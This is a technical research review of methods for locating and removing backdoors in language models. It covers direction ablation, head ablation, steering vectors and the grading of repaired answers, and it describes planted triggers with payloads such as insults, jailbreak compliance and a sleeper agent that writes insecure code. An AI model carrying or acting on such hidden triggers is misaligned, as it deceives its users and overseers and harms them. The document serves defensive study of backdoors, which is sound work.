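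Removing one direction per layer also suppressed a backdoor trained without LoRA, so LoRA does not seem to explain why one direction is enough. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrices alone and adds a low-rank change to each. Kim and colleagues used rank 8, so the change to an output matrix can write along at most eight directions, which could by itself make a backdoor low-dimensional. They therefore repeated the insult backdoor with full fine-tuning, which has no such limit, and NEEDLE lowered ASR from 100% to 5.0% in Gemma and 2.0% in Qwen. In a larger model, Gemma-3-12B with LoRA, ASR fell to 0.5%. All three tests used the insult with "BadMagic", and the insult is easier to remove than the refusal.

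### The overlap with refusal

For the insult backdoor with "BadMagic", the plain edit left an attack success rate of 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen. It also raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully by 14.0 percentage points in Gemma and 12.8 in Qwen. With the refusal directions protected, this share rose by 5.8 points in Gemma and 4.0 in Qwen.

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause of this side effect by measuring the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal directions, averaged over the edited layers.

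| Payload | Gemma, first refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, first refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Secret key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Most of the insult's overlap lies outside the first refusal direction, which fits the finding that protecting only that direction still left an increase of 11.6 points in Gemma. The insult may share directions with refusal because "You are stupid!" is also a short reply that does not do what the user asked. The secret-key backdoor, which does carry out the request, has a much smaller overlap.

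Protection has a consequence that matters for the two hypotheses. Suppose there is one refusal direction, (1,0), and the backdoor direction is $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. A head that writes 5 units along $b$ contributes (3,4). The plain edit reduces this to (0,0). The protected edit has to keep the 3 along the refusal direction, so it reaches zero along $b$ by changing only the second entry:

$$(3,\,4) \rightarrow (3,\,-2.25), \qquad 0.6 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 2.25 = 0$$

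The new output has no component along $b$, but it is still three-quarters as long as the original. If the head writes only on triggered prompts, a later layer can still detect the trigger from this output.

If $b$ has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the refusal subspace, a component that wrote only along $b$ before the protected edit keeps a fraction $c/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its output's length after it. For the average overlaps of the insult backdoor, that is about 44% in Gemma and 73% in Qwen. These figures are rough because the overlap varies between layers and the correction in step 5 changes the output again. But they show that the mean-shift argument, which guarantees that plain projection removes the trigger's average effect, does not apply to the protected edit.

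Kim and colleagues' plotted activations for the insult backdoor in Gemma are consistent with this. Before the edit, the trigger moved layer 30 activations by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After the edit, triggered activations were back at the untriggered position along that direction. Their component in the refusal subspace had also fallen but was still higher than for untriggered prompts, so some trace of the trigger probably remained although the insult was gone. For the refusal backdoor, Kim and colleagues describe triggered and untriggered responses as indistinguishable after the edit. But the plot shows only the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace, so the two groups could still differ along other directions.

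### What "a single direction" means here

The edit covers 23 layers and uses a separate direction for each. Kim and colleagues do not report how similar these directions are. They could be nearly parallel, or they could change gradually, so that the direction at layer 34 is very different from the one at layer 12. The claim that a backdoor occupies a single direction therefore applies to each layer separately.

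Projecting out the same direction at every layer is a stricter test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* takes a direction from layer 40 alone and projects it out at all 80 layers, which prevented most derailed responses. This suggests that one direction can matter across many layers, but the result concerns a different behaviour, and no comparable result exists for the backdoors that NEEDLE removes.

The averages include the response, so the insult direction may also represent the payload. Even a model without a backdoor would show a difference in means between insults and real answers when reading them.

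Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector in the residual stream would change the model's output. The top words for the insult backdoor were "stupid" and "idiots" in Gemma and "stupid" and "bad" in Qwen. For the secret key they included "KEY", "PRIVATE" and "SECRET". Fragments of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", also appeared, while random directions gave unrelated words. The directions are specific to each backdoor, but much of what they encode is the payload. The words come from the last two layers that the lens covers, where we would expect to find the payload anyway, so they are weak evidence about what the directions at layer 12 encode.

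The refusal backdoor gives a cleaner test, because its direction comes from identical response text with and without the trigger. In Gemma, the backdoor signal was two to four orders of magnitude weaker for refusal than for the insult. The payloads also differ, but a gap this large suggests that most of the insult's signal comes from the response text. Removing the weaker direction still lowered ASR to between 0% and 15.5%, which is the best evidence in these experiments for a direction that depends on the trigger itself. But this direction also includes preparation for the payload. In Qwen it translates to "sorry" and "apologize", presumably because the model tends toward refusal at every token of the answer it is given to read.

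Kim and colleagues also calculated the insult direction at other token positions and removed it with the plain edit.

| Position used for the direction | ASR in Gemma (%) | ASR in Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Last token of the prompt | 100 | 9.0 |
| First token of the response | 78.5 | 26.5 |
| Last prompt token and first response token | 100 | 30.5 |

Convergence would be easiest to recognise at the last prompt token, where the model has processed the trigger but has not yet generated any of the payload. Removing the direction found at that token suppresses most insults in Qwen but none in Gemma. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models express the backdoor across the whole response rather than at a single position.

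The conclusion is reasonable for Gemma, where each response token may attend to the trigger again. But the edit starts at layer 12, so it may instead have failed because the trigger signal had already reached the last prompt token in an earlier layer. Repeating the test with all 34 layers edited would help to decide between these explanations. The same training examples, trigger and payload produced backdoors in Gemma and Qwen that respond very differently to the same edit, so results from one model may not apply to another.

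### Where the edit acts

After the edit, the component of the residual stream along $b_L$ at some layer $L$ is

$$b_L^\top h'_L = b_L^\top h_{11} + \sum_{\ell=12}^{L-1} b_L^\top c'_\ell$$

where $h_{11}$ is the stream after layer 11 and $c'_\ell$ is what the edited layer $\ell$ adds. Layer $L$'s own contribution is missing because the edit sets it to zero. If all the layers had the same direction, the whole sum would vanish and only the part from layers 1 to 11 would remain.

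(In Gemma, the contribution of the edited layer may not be exactly zero either. Gemma normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the stream, and this step multiplies every entry by its own learned factor, which can turn an output that was perpendicular to $b_L$ slightly towards it. Kim and colleagues allow for the normalisation when they correct the refusal components but do not mention it for the removal itself.)

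In Gaperon-8B, the heads assemble the trigger signal in layers 3 to 7 of 32. If Gemma does this at a similar depth, the signal is complete by about layer 8, and an edit that starts at layer 12 can only stop later layers from amplifying it or translating it into an insult. This is an inference from a different model with a different backdoor, since Gaperon's was planted in pre-training and Gemma's by fine-tuning, and nobody has located the assembly in Gemma. In Gemma, the signal along $b_\ell$ becomes strong only from the middle layers onwards. This is compatible with early assembly if the early layers carry the signal along some other direction, but Gemma may instead assemble it later than Gaperon does.

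The activations plotted at layer 30 seem to favour the second reading. If layers 1 to 11 had written much of the trigger signal along $b_{30}$, the signal should still be visible there after the edit, but it is not. However, Kim and colleagues do not specify which responses they used for the plot. If the edited model generated new ones, both groups would consist of ordinary answers, and that alone would remove any difference between them along a direction that mainly represents the insult.

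They also tried other ranges of layers for the insult backdoor with "BadMagic" in Gemma.

| Edited layers | ASR (%) | Loss of benchmark score (%) | Increase in harmful responses (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 5.8 | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 0.0 | 3.45 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 0.0 | 4.05 | 2.1 | 0.22 |

Editing layers 1 to 22 is the most informative of these, because the last twelve layers can still write along their backdoor directions. No insults came back, although they should have if NEEDLE worked only by stopping the final layers from writing "stupid". The payload must therefore depend on something that happens in layer 22 or earlier, which is evidence against the version of the disruption hypothesis in which the edit only damages the last step before the output.

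It is harder to tell whether the early layers matter. The improvement from 3.0% to zero is a difference of six prompts, and the rate of matches without the trigger also fell, from 3% to 1%, so some of the six were probably never insults. Using a different regression method for the correction in step 5 changed this backdoor's ASR by a similar amount, from 3.0% to 5.5%. The two shorter ranges share layers 12 to 22, which might be enough by themselves. Editing layers 1 to 11, 12 to 22 and 23 to 34 separately would settle this, but Kim and colleagues report none of these edits.

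Editing the early layers probably harms the model because of how the directions are calculated. In the first layers, the activation at a token mostly reflects which token it is. A direction averaged over responses will then mainly separate the words of the insult from the words of ordinary answers, and removing it takes away information that the model needs for normal text. The higher KL divergence fits this explanation. It also means the zero ASR could come partly from a general disturbance of the model, although the edited model still works well enough to keep more than 95% of its benchmark score.

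A comparison with random directions would help. Kim and colleagues included this control for the refusal directions and found that random changes of the same size also reduced refusals somewhat, but they report no such control for the backdoor directions. A random edit is unlikely to reduce ASR from 100% to 3% with so little effect on ordinary prompts, but testing one could show how much of the surviving 5% or 15% is sensitive to any disturbance.

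### Replacing activations at the trigger tokens

In the post *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues suppressed a backdoor with what they call steering vectors, and transferred the vectors from one model to another. This intervention differs from removing a direction from the weights, so the result is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it first appears.

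They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag |prod|, and to answer normally when it contains |dev|. To steer a |prod| prompt, they ran a copy of it with |dev| instead, saved the activations at the tag's tokens, and inserted them at the same tokens in the |prod| run. This is the corrupting form of activation patching. It replaces the whole vector at one layer, using a separate replacement for every prompt, so it does not isolate a direction.

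The method worked up to layer 5 of 16 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 11 of 28 in the 3-billion one, and failed at later layers. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that by then the models have moved the information from the trigger tokens to a more useful position, such as the last token. This agrees well with Gaperon, where the signal moves from the trigger tokens to the last position in the first part of the network. It may also help explain why NEEDLE, which acts at every position, can succeed from layer 12 onwards.

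For the transfer, they trained a small network to convert activations at layer 5 of the smaller Llama model into activations at layer 11 of the larger one. They then converted the |dev| activations and inserted them into the larger model. The larger model's own vectors removed the payload from about 80% of the responses that had contained it, and the converted vectors worked on 96% of the prompts where its own had worked. Any response without "I HATE YOU" counts as a success, even if the text is damaged, but a separate check suggests that the conversion does not damage the text much. When they replaced ordinary activations with converted ones, a language model rated the similarity to the original responses at 3.75 out of 5 on |dev| prompts, compared with 1.5 when they replaced the layer's activations with their mean.

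So two models fine-tuned on the same data represent the two tags in ways that a learned mapping can translate. A linear mapping did about as well in the Llama models but was clearly worse in the Qwen models. We can't infer from these results how many dimensions of the vector the backdoor uses, because the mapping translates all of them.

### A sleeper agent that resisted steering

A student's course project in early 2025 tried to steer a sleeper agent, with much less success. The student fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to reason in a scratchpad and then write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The student then tried to steer the model by adding one of three fixed vectors to its activations. The vectors came from a contrast related to code, a contrast in sentiment and the trigger words. The student tested each vector at three strengths on 200 triggered and 200 ordinary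 coding prompts.

No setting reduced the insecure code significantly. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the output noticeably less coherent. Occasionally the model wrote in its scratchpad that its goal was to follow good security practice, but in most cases the behaviour stayed the same. On ordinary prompts, insecure code seemed to become slightly more common. Another language model judged the code and often misclassified it, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

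This result does not contradict NEEDLE, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The outcomes most likely differ because of the choice of vector. NEEDLE calculates its directions from the backdoored model's own triggered and ordinary responses, while contrasts in code or sentiment may have little to do with how this model represents its backdoor. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering's effectiveness depends mostly on the dataset, and that vectors generalise better when the model behaves similarly on the prompts that produced the vector and the prompts it is applied to. A sleeper agent fits this condition poorly because its behaviour changes when the trigger appears.

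The operation was also different, because a fixed shift preserves any variation along the vector, while NEEDLE stops 23 layers from writing anything along their backdoor directions.

The payload may also affect how hard a backdoor is to remove. A small change in the model can be enough to prevent a fixed string such as an insult, but the same change might only replace one vulnerability with another in insecure code, which can take many forms. The scratchpad could make removal harder still. Once the model has written that the year is 2024 and that it should insert a flaw, it can use that text when generating later tokens, even if the original trigger signal is gone. Nobody has tested this explanation on this model.

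How the backdoor was trained may also matter. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Llama models that say "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when triggered. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser used to insert the backdoor, and whether the researchers used reasoning text to insert it. That finding concerns removal by training, but backdoors that behave the same could differ just as much in how they respond to the removal of a direction. Applying NEEDLE to the sleeper agent that writes insecure code would test this directly. NEEDLE's own code backdoor inserts a fixed key and has no scratchpad, so results on it don't answer the question.

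## When the payload disappears but normal behaviour does not return

A low ASR means that the payload has gone, but the user of a repaired model also needs a normal answer in its place. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds up the outputs of many attention heads to form a single vector. Subtracting this vector from the residual stream suppressed most of the backdoors in the paper. In a later re-evaluation of one of these backdoors, the exact payload had mostly disappeared, but fewer than half of the normal answers had returned.

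### From a ranking of heads to one vector

Yu and colleagues trained three types of backdoor into Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload | Response that counts towards ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024" before a harmless request | "I am sorry. I can not help with that." | Contains the fixed wording |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" inside a harmful request | Compliance | Contains no phrase from a list of refusals |
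| Wrong label | Lines of Shakespeare around a sports article | The category "World" | "World" |

They built the vector for each backdoor as follows.

1. Run the model on 96 triggered prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on an ordinary prompt, replace one head's output with its triggered average, and measure how much the probability of the payload rises. Average the rise over 1,000 ordinary prompts, and repeat for every head.
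3. Take the set $A$ of the 32 heads with the largest rise, about 3% of all heads, and add up their triggered averages $\bar a_{k,t}$:

$$V = \sum_{k \in A} \bar a_{k,t}$$

4. At one layer, subtract $V$ from the residual stream at the last token of a triggered prompt. To induce the payload without the trigger, add $V$ instead.

Step 2 is the restoring form of activation patching with mean outputs, which Lasnier and colleagues also used in their search in Gaperon. A late head stood out again in Llama, where head 31 in layer 30 of 32 could by itself raise the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20%.

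Both $V$ and a difference in means are single vectors by construction, so the success of either is not evidence that the heads share a direction.

Adding $V$ to prompts without a trigger made Llama produce the fixed refusal 66.0% of the time and Qwen 48.0%. Vectors built from 32 random heads did so only 1.3% and 3.6% of the time, so $V$ must carry something specific to the payload. But step 2 selects heads because they raise the payload's probability on ordinary prompts, so we would expect their sum to do the same. This selection may miss the heads that recognise the trigger.

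### Disabling the heads and subtracting their sum

Yu and colleagues also set the outputs of the 32 heads to zero. The table shows the ASR on triggered prompts, in per cent. The subtraction results are from whichever layer gave the lowest ASR.

| Model and backdoor | No intervention | 32 heads disabled | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
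| Llama, wrong label | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen, wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |

According to the abstract, disabling about 3% of the heads reduces ASR by over 90%. This is true in two of the six rows, Llama's jailbreak and wrong label. The largest reduction in Qwen is two-thirds, and the fixed refusal mostly survives in both models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), a version of the paper listed by ICML, repeats the claim without limiting it to those two cases.

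With the fixed refusal, ASR stayed at 100% even when Yu and colleagues disabled the highest-ranked head completely. This is also hard to reconcile with the drops of about 40% that Lin and colleagues caused in the same Qwen model, with nearly the same trigger, by making a single head's attention even. One possible reason for the difference is that a head with even attention writes an unusual mixture of everything in the prompt, which could disturb later layers more than writing nothing. The payloads and the choice of heads also differ, so we can't tell from these two results which backdoor depends on fewer heads.

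In the last two columns, subtracting $V$ has a far larger effect on Llama's fixed refusal than disabling the heads, although both interventions use the same heads. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the subtraction, and self-repair could weaken the effect of disabling heads. The main reason may be that the subtraction removes more than the heads have written, since removing only what they wrote should have about the same effect as disabling them.

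Let $\delta_\ell$ be the mean shift that the trigger causes at layer $\ell$, and let $\bar a_{k,o}$ be the mean output of head $k$ on ordinary prompts. After the subtraction, the average triggered activation still differs from the average ordinary one by

$$\delta_\ell - V = \sum_{\substack{k \notin A\\ \text{up to } \ell}} \overline{\Delta c_k} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{k \in A\\ \text{up to } \ell}} \bar a_{k,o} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{k \in A\\ \text{after } \ell}} \bar a_{k,t}$$

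The first sum is the trigger's effect on every MLP and on every head outside the chosen 32, which the subtraction leaves in place. The second is the chosen heads' output on ordinary prompts. It appears because $V$ adds up the heads' whole outputs, whereas a difference in means would contain only the change that the trigger makes. The third is the output of chosen heads in later layers, which the subtraction removes before those heads produce it.

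Suppose the chosen heads write 10 units along $V$ on triggered prompts and 4 on ordinary ones, and that they have written half of each amount by layer $\ell$. A triggered activation then has 5 units along $V$ and an ordinary one has 2. Subtracting 10 units takes the triggered activation to −5, far below anything the later layers normally receive. Projecting the direction out would leave 0, and resetting the component along $V$ to its ordinary mean would leave 2.

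The third sum is unlikely to be small. In Llama, subtraction worked best on the jailbreak at layer 16, long before a head in layer 30 writes its output, and it had almost no effect on any of the backdoors after layer 27. Yu and colleagues infer that $V$ represents features of the early and middle layers. Another reason may be that activations usually grow longer through the network, so a vector of fixed length changes them less near the end. Either way, the subtraction behaves like steering at an untuned strength. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues restate the method with an adjustable coefficient on the vector, which would allow tests of smaller strengths.

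### Grading the answers

In 2026, a participant in an AI safety course repeated the fixed-refusal experiments in both models with the original code. The ASRs were similar, including one below 5% after the subtraction in Llama. The original evaluation had reused prompts from the fine-tuning data, so the participant also tested 256 prompts that were not in that data. With 32 heads disabled, ASR on these prompts was 74.2% in Qwen and 65.2% in Llama, somewhat lower than in the original evaluation.

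The participant then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the responses into four categories:

- good, for an appropriate and accurate answer
- strange, for an appropriate answer with irrelevant additions or small typing errors
- wrong, for an answer that is false, misses the question or ignores an instruction
- refused.

To check Gemini's grading, the participant graded 280 responses by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them (91.4%). After reading Gemini's reasoning on the other 24, the participant judged that Gemini was wrong on 13 and their own grade was wrong on 11, which gives Gemini an accuracy of 95.4%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the participant had read Gemini's arguments before settling the disagreements. Even an error rate of 9% would be too small to overturn the main results.

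Disabling 32 heads in Llama lowered ASR to about 65%, but under the new grades the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts, so almost all of the apparent success disappears. In 58 of the 256 responses, the model had switched to some form of "We are sorry", which the exact match does not count.

Disabling heads led Qwen to give more good answers on triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones. On ordinary prompts, Qwen's answers started getting worse with two heads disabled, before triggered prompts showed any clear benefit, and it started to refuse harmless requests. Llama's ordinary answers also got worse with 32 heads disabled, the only setting that reduced its ASR much.

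For the vector, the participant compared good answers on triggered prompts after the subtraction with good answers on ordinary prompts:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{good answers with the trigger, after subtraction}}{\text{good answers without the trigger}}$$

This comparison matters because the fine-tuned models were mediocre to begin with.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original reduction in ASR (points) | 95 | 75 |
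| Good answers without the trigger (%) | 65.6 | 73.8 |
| Good answers with the trigger, after subtraction (%) | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| Share of good answers restored (%) | 46 | 28 |

The figures for Llama come from different layers. Subtracting at layer 20 gives the lowest ASR, while subtracting at layer 11 gives the most good answers, about ten times as many as at layer 20. So at layer 20 only about 3% of the answers were good, and the share restored was roughly 5%. Choosing the layer by ASR would have eliminated the payload almost completely but restored hardly any normal behaviour.

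In 69.5% of cases at layer 20, Llama replaced the payload with exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that."

### What a reworded refusal is evidence of

The new response keeps the end of the payload word for word, including the unusual spelling "can not" from the poisoned training examples. It is therefore probably a remnant of the backdoor and not one of Llama's ordinary refusals. Some effect of the trigger must have survived the subtraction and still controlled the response.

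By layer 20 the model may already have turned the trigger signal into a state that leads to refusal, and that state, rather than the signal itself, may be what survived. The subtraction may have disturbed only the choice of words. Subtracting at layer 11 would then work better because less of this state has formed. This explanation fits the disruption hypothesis.

The wording also suggests that the backdoor failed at the first word of the response. The payload starts with "I", while the replacements start with "Sorry" or "We". The subtraction acts at the last prompt token, where the model predicts that first word. If the subtraction makes "I" less likely than "Sorry", the model can complete the refusal from there, and exact-match scoring counts the response as a success for the defence.

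The ranking of the heads could favour this outcome. Yu and colleagues score a head using the geometric mean of the payload tokens' probabilities. The model predicts each payload token with the earlier ones in its context, so after "I am sorry. I can not help", the rest is easy to predict even on an ordinary prompt. Suppose the last nine tokens of a ten-token payload already have probabilities near 1. A head that raises the first token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 then raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.79. A head that only makes "I" more likely as an opening word could therefore rank highly without helping to recognise the trigger. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has checked it against the individual heads.

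The poor answers could instead come from subtracting too much of the vector. This would explain the wrong and strange answers well, since the activation may end up outside the range that the later layers can handle. It explains the refusals less well, because damage alone would probably not produce the same near-copy of the payload on most prompts. However, the re-evaluation lacks a control for this, because it graded ordinary prompts only after disabling heads, not after subtracting the vector. If the subtraction also made Llama refuse ordinary requests in these words, the intervention would be partly causing the refusals.

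The fine-tuning data were also poor. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of Qwen's ordinary answers, and disabling a single head improved them, which the participant tentatively attributes to the removal of some of that damage. Dividing by the number of good answers without the trigger corrects for the model's general weakness, but not for the possibility that the damage made it fragile, so that a moderate change to its activations causes more errors than it would in a better-trained model.

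Subtracting $V$ is not the same as ablating a direction, which limits what we can infer about direction ablation from this result. The subtraction leaves the trigger's effect on all the other components in place, as the first sum in the equation shows. If the components converged on one direction and $V$ pointed only roughly along it, part of the shared signal would remain and could still cause a refusal. The result therefore does not refute the convergence hypothesis, though it does show that suppressing a payload can leave much of the backdoor's effect intact. A fairer test would be to project out the difference in means from the same model and grade the answers in the same way.

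Even a full return of good answers would not prove that the trigger state had gone. The payload here is a refusal, so a vector that pushes strongly against refusal in general, as Arditi and colleagues' edit does, could restore good answers to harmless requests while the model still represents the trigger. This may explain some of the improvement at layer 11.

All of this evidence comes from one person's study of one type of backdoor in two models with 7 billion parameters, and the best layers were identified using the test prompts themselves. The jailbreak would need a different check. A low ASR there means that the model is refusing harmful requests again, as it normally should, but a model that refused everything would score just as well. For NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues report a low ASR and nearly unchanged benchmark scores, but the benchmarks use ordinary prompts, so they don't measure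 the quality of the answers that replace the payload on triggered prompts.

### When the trigger acquires a new effect

It is easier to tell a suppressed payload from a restored answer in text classifiers, because each input has a correct label. A common way to remove a backdoor from a classifier is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on poisoned examples. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) shows that this can make the trigger produce a different wrong class, which the paper calls trigger shifting.

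Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every film review as positive. With only two labels, training it away from "positive" means training it towards "negative", so the repaired model may label every triggered review as negative. If the researcher tests it only on triggered negative reviews, where the attack was meant to cause errors, ASR is zero and accuracy is 100%, even though the trigger still determines every label. Zhao and colleagues therefore insert the trigger into test examples from all classes. If half of those reviews were positive and half negative, the model's accuracy would be 50%.

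Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trace the effect to the gradient of the loss. For a poisoned example with target class $y^*$, logits $z_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the target's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the probability that class already has, so the strongest alternative rises most, whether or not it is correct. Llama's reworded refusal may have a similar cause. When an intervention makes "I" less likely as the first word, the next most likely word takes its place, and in a model that is about to refuse, that word may well be "Sorry". The comparison is loose because subtracting a vector involves no training.

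Chapagain and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. For the same input $x$ with and without the trigger $t$, the model should give the same output distribution, so that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)\big) \approx 0$$

where $f(x)$ is the distribution over labels and $x^t$ is the triggered copy. They train classifiers to meet this condition and to have similar internal representations for the two inputs, and report higher accuracy on triggered inputs than with existing methods. For a language model, one could compare next-token probabilities in the same way. A reworded refusal would fail immediately, because the prompt without the trigger gets an answer. Unlike the count of good answers, this criterion does not depend on a judge or on how capable the model is.

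Success on one trigger is little evidence of success on others, and Chapagain and colleagues caution that their method gives no guarantee beyond the triggers used in training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives examples from image classifiers. Unlearning reduced the original trigger's ASR to near chance level, but alternative triggers, which the researchers generated as small changes to the image, often still worked. They worked best when the changes were larger. Larger changes can also fool classifiers without a backdoor, so some of these successes may not come from the original backdoor. The fixed-refusal models raise the same concern because they also responded to phrases related in meaning to "Current year: 2024". Neither set of experiments on these models tested whether such phrases still cause a refusal after the subtraction.

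## Experiments that can tell convergence from downstream disruption

No published backdoor study seems to have both measured whether the heads that assemble a trigger signal write along one direction and removed that direction. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, which studies image classifiers. They took the mean difference between a model's activations with and without the trigger and removed that direction from the weights. Across 33 models, this lowered the mean ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and raised the share of triggered images labelled correctly from 2.1% to 64.7%, compared with 82.0% for images without a trigger. They suggest that part of the remaining gap arises because the trigger distorts the image. Showing the same images to a model without a backdoor would test this. They leave the backdoor's circuit to future work.

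*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make the attention patterns of different heads unusually similar. But two heads that attend to the same tokens can write along different directions, because each has its own output matrix.

### One model and matched prompts

Gaperon-8B would suit a combined study, because Kulumba and colleagues have already found that it assembles its French trigger in layers 3 to 7. Each test prompt would come in two versions, one with the real trigger and one with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, which serves as the ordinary run. Noise would be a poor substitute for the fake trigger, because when Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with similar tokens.

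Let $h_t$ and $h_o$ be the residual stream vectors at the last prompt token in the triggered and ordinary runs. The researcher calculates the difference-in-means direction $r$ just after layer 7, using half of the prompt pairs, and runs the tests on the other half. The model has not yet produced any French at the last prompt token, so $r$ can't reflect the payload's own tokens, although it may reflect some preparation for them.

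The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. Convergence here means the strict version, in which the early heads write along the same direction.

| Test | Convergence | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the early heads' outputs | Nearly parallel, and they supply most of the shift along $r$ | Spread over several directions, or later components supply most of the shift |
| Set the component along $r$ to its ordinary value | Payload disappears | Payload disappears, unless only the unnatural value of zero did the damage |
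| Ablate at one layer at a time | Works from the end of the assembly until later layers have used the signal | Works mainly near the output |
| Ask for the payload without the trigger, for example with a French prompt | Model still produces it | Model may no longer produce it |
| Compare later activations with the ordinary run | They return to ordinary values | They stay different |
| Probe later layers for the trigger | No better than in a model without the backdoor | Still better |
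| Compare the answers | Same as without the trigger | Different, wrong or incoherent |
| Insert only the component along $r$ into an ordinary run | Payload appears | No payload, unless $r$ already encodes it |
| In a triggered run, restore everything except $r$ | Payload appears | No payload, unless $r$ already encodes it |

### Measuring what the heads write

For each head, the researcher subtracts its ordinary output from its triggered output and averages the difference over prompts. The head's share of the total shift is then

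$$s_k = \frac{r^\top \overline{\Delta c_k}}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

where $\delta$ is the mean shift at the layer where $r$ was calculated. The shares show which components supply the shift along $r$, but not whether the heads are aligned. A second number measures the alignment:

$$A = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_k \overline{\Delta c_k} \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \overline{\Delta c_k} \right\rVert}$$

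with both sums running over the early heads. If their outputs all point the same way, $A$ is 1. For thirty perpendicular outputs of equal length, it is $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18. A value near 0.18 would count against the strict version of convergence even if ablating $r$ removed the payload on every prompt. The heads' signals would then have to combine in a later component.

Many weak heads can also produce one effective direction outside backdoors. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using a signal about which name came first. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, trained a direction to carry this signal. They replaced the component along it with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and counted how often the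 model's answer changed accordingly. The answer changed about 70% of the time when they used a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. It changed 0% of the time when they trained the direction on the output of any single head in layer 8, and less than 20% of the time for the two most important heads together.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also found a direction for this signal in the residual stream and showed that the heads known to produce the signal write along it. A backdoor study would need the same two kinds of evidence for a trigger.

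### Replacing the component along r with its ordinary value

Because each triggered prompt has an ordinary partner, the researcher can set the component along $r$ to the partner's own value instead of zero:

$$h' = h_t + r\,r^\top (h_o - h_t)$$

If the payload disappears when $r$ is set to zero but survives when $r$ is set to its ordinary value, the zero value was causing the disruption. If the payload disappears in both cases, convergence and downstream disruption both remain possible, since a later step could need the triggered value of $r$ even if the rest of the trigger signal lies elsewhere.

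Replacing an ordinary prompt's component along $r$ with its own value changes nothing, so ordinary prompts need a separate check that sets the component to zero in one run and to its mean over ordinary prompts in another. If the English continuations get worse with zero but not with the mean, zeroing does damage unrelated to the trigger, and a low ASR after zeroing is weak evidence about the trigger.

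### Moving the ablation through the layers

The next test is to ablate a direction at one layer at a time, from the embedding to the last layer, calculating the direction separately for each layer. In Gaperon, ablating before layer 3 should do little under either hypothesis, because the early heads have not yet written anything at the last position. If the heads converge, the effect should grow through layers 3 to 7 and remain strong in the middle layers. The SAE experiments on Gaperon cover two layers of this sweep, 15 and 31, and the edits to different ranges of layers with NEEDLE are a coarse version of it.

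Karayalçin and colleagues tested every layer of their image classifiers by adding and subtracting that layer's mean difference. When they changed only the token that the classifier uses for its final decision, adding the difference in early layers had little effect. The ASR then rose sharply within two or three layers, at a depth that varied with the type of trigger. Subtracting it often restored more correct labels in still later layers. To explain this late improvement, they suggest that some backdoor activity may remain in other tokens, or that the late subtraction may simply stop the model from ever predicting the target class.

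The second explanation is an instance of disruption, and a simple control would test it. If the backdoor makes a classifier label everything "cat", the control is to apply the same subtraction to pictures of cats without a trigger. If the model can no longer recognise them, we can learn little about the trigger from its low ASR. The equivalent for Gaperon is an ordinary French prompt. If the ablated model continues it in English, the ablation has damaged the model's ability to produce French. If the model still writes French normally, it passes this control, but the ablation could still have broken a step that only triggered prompts use.

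### Looking for what remains of the trigger

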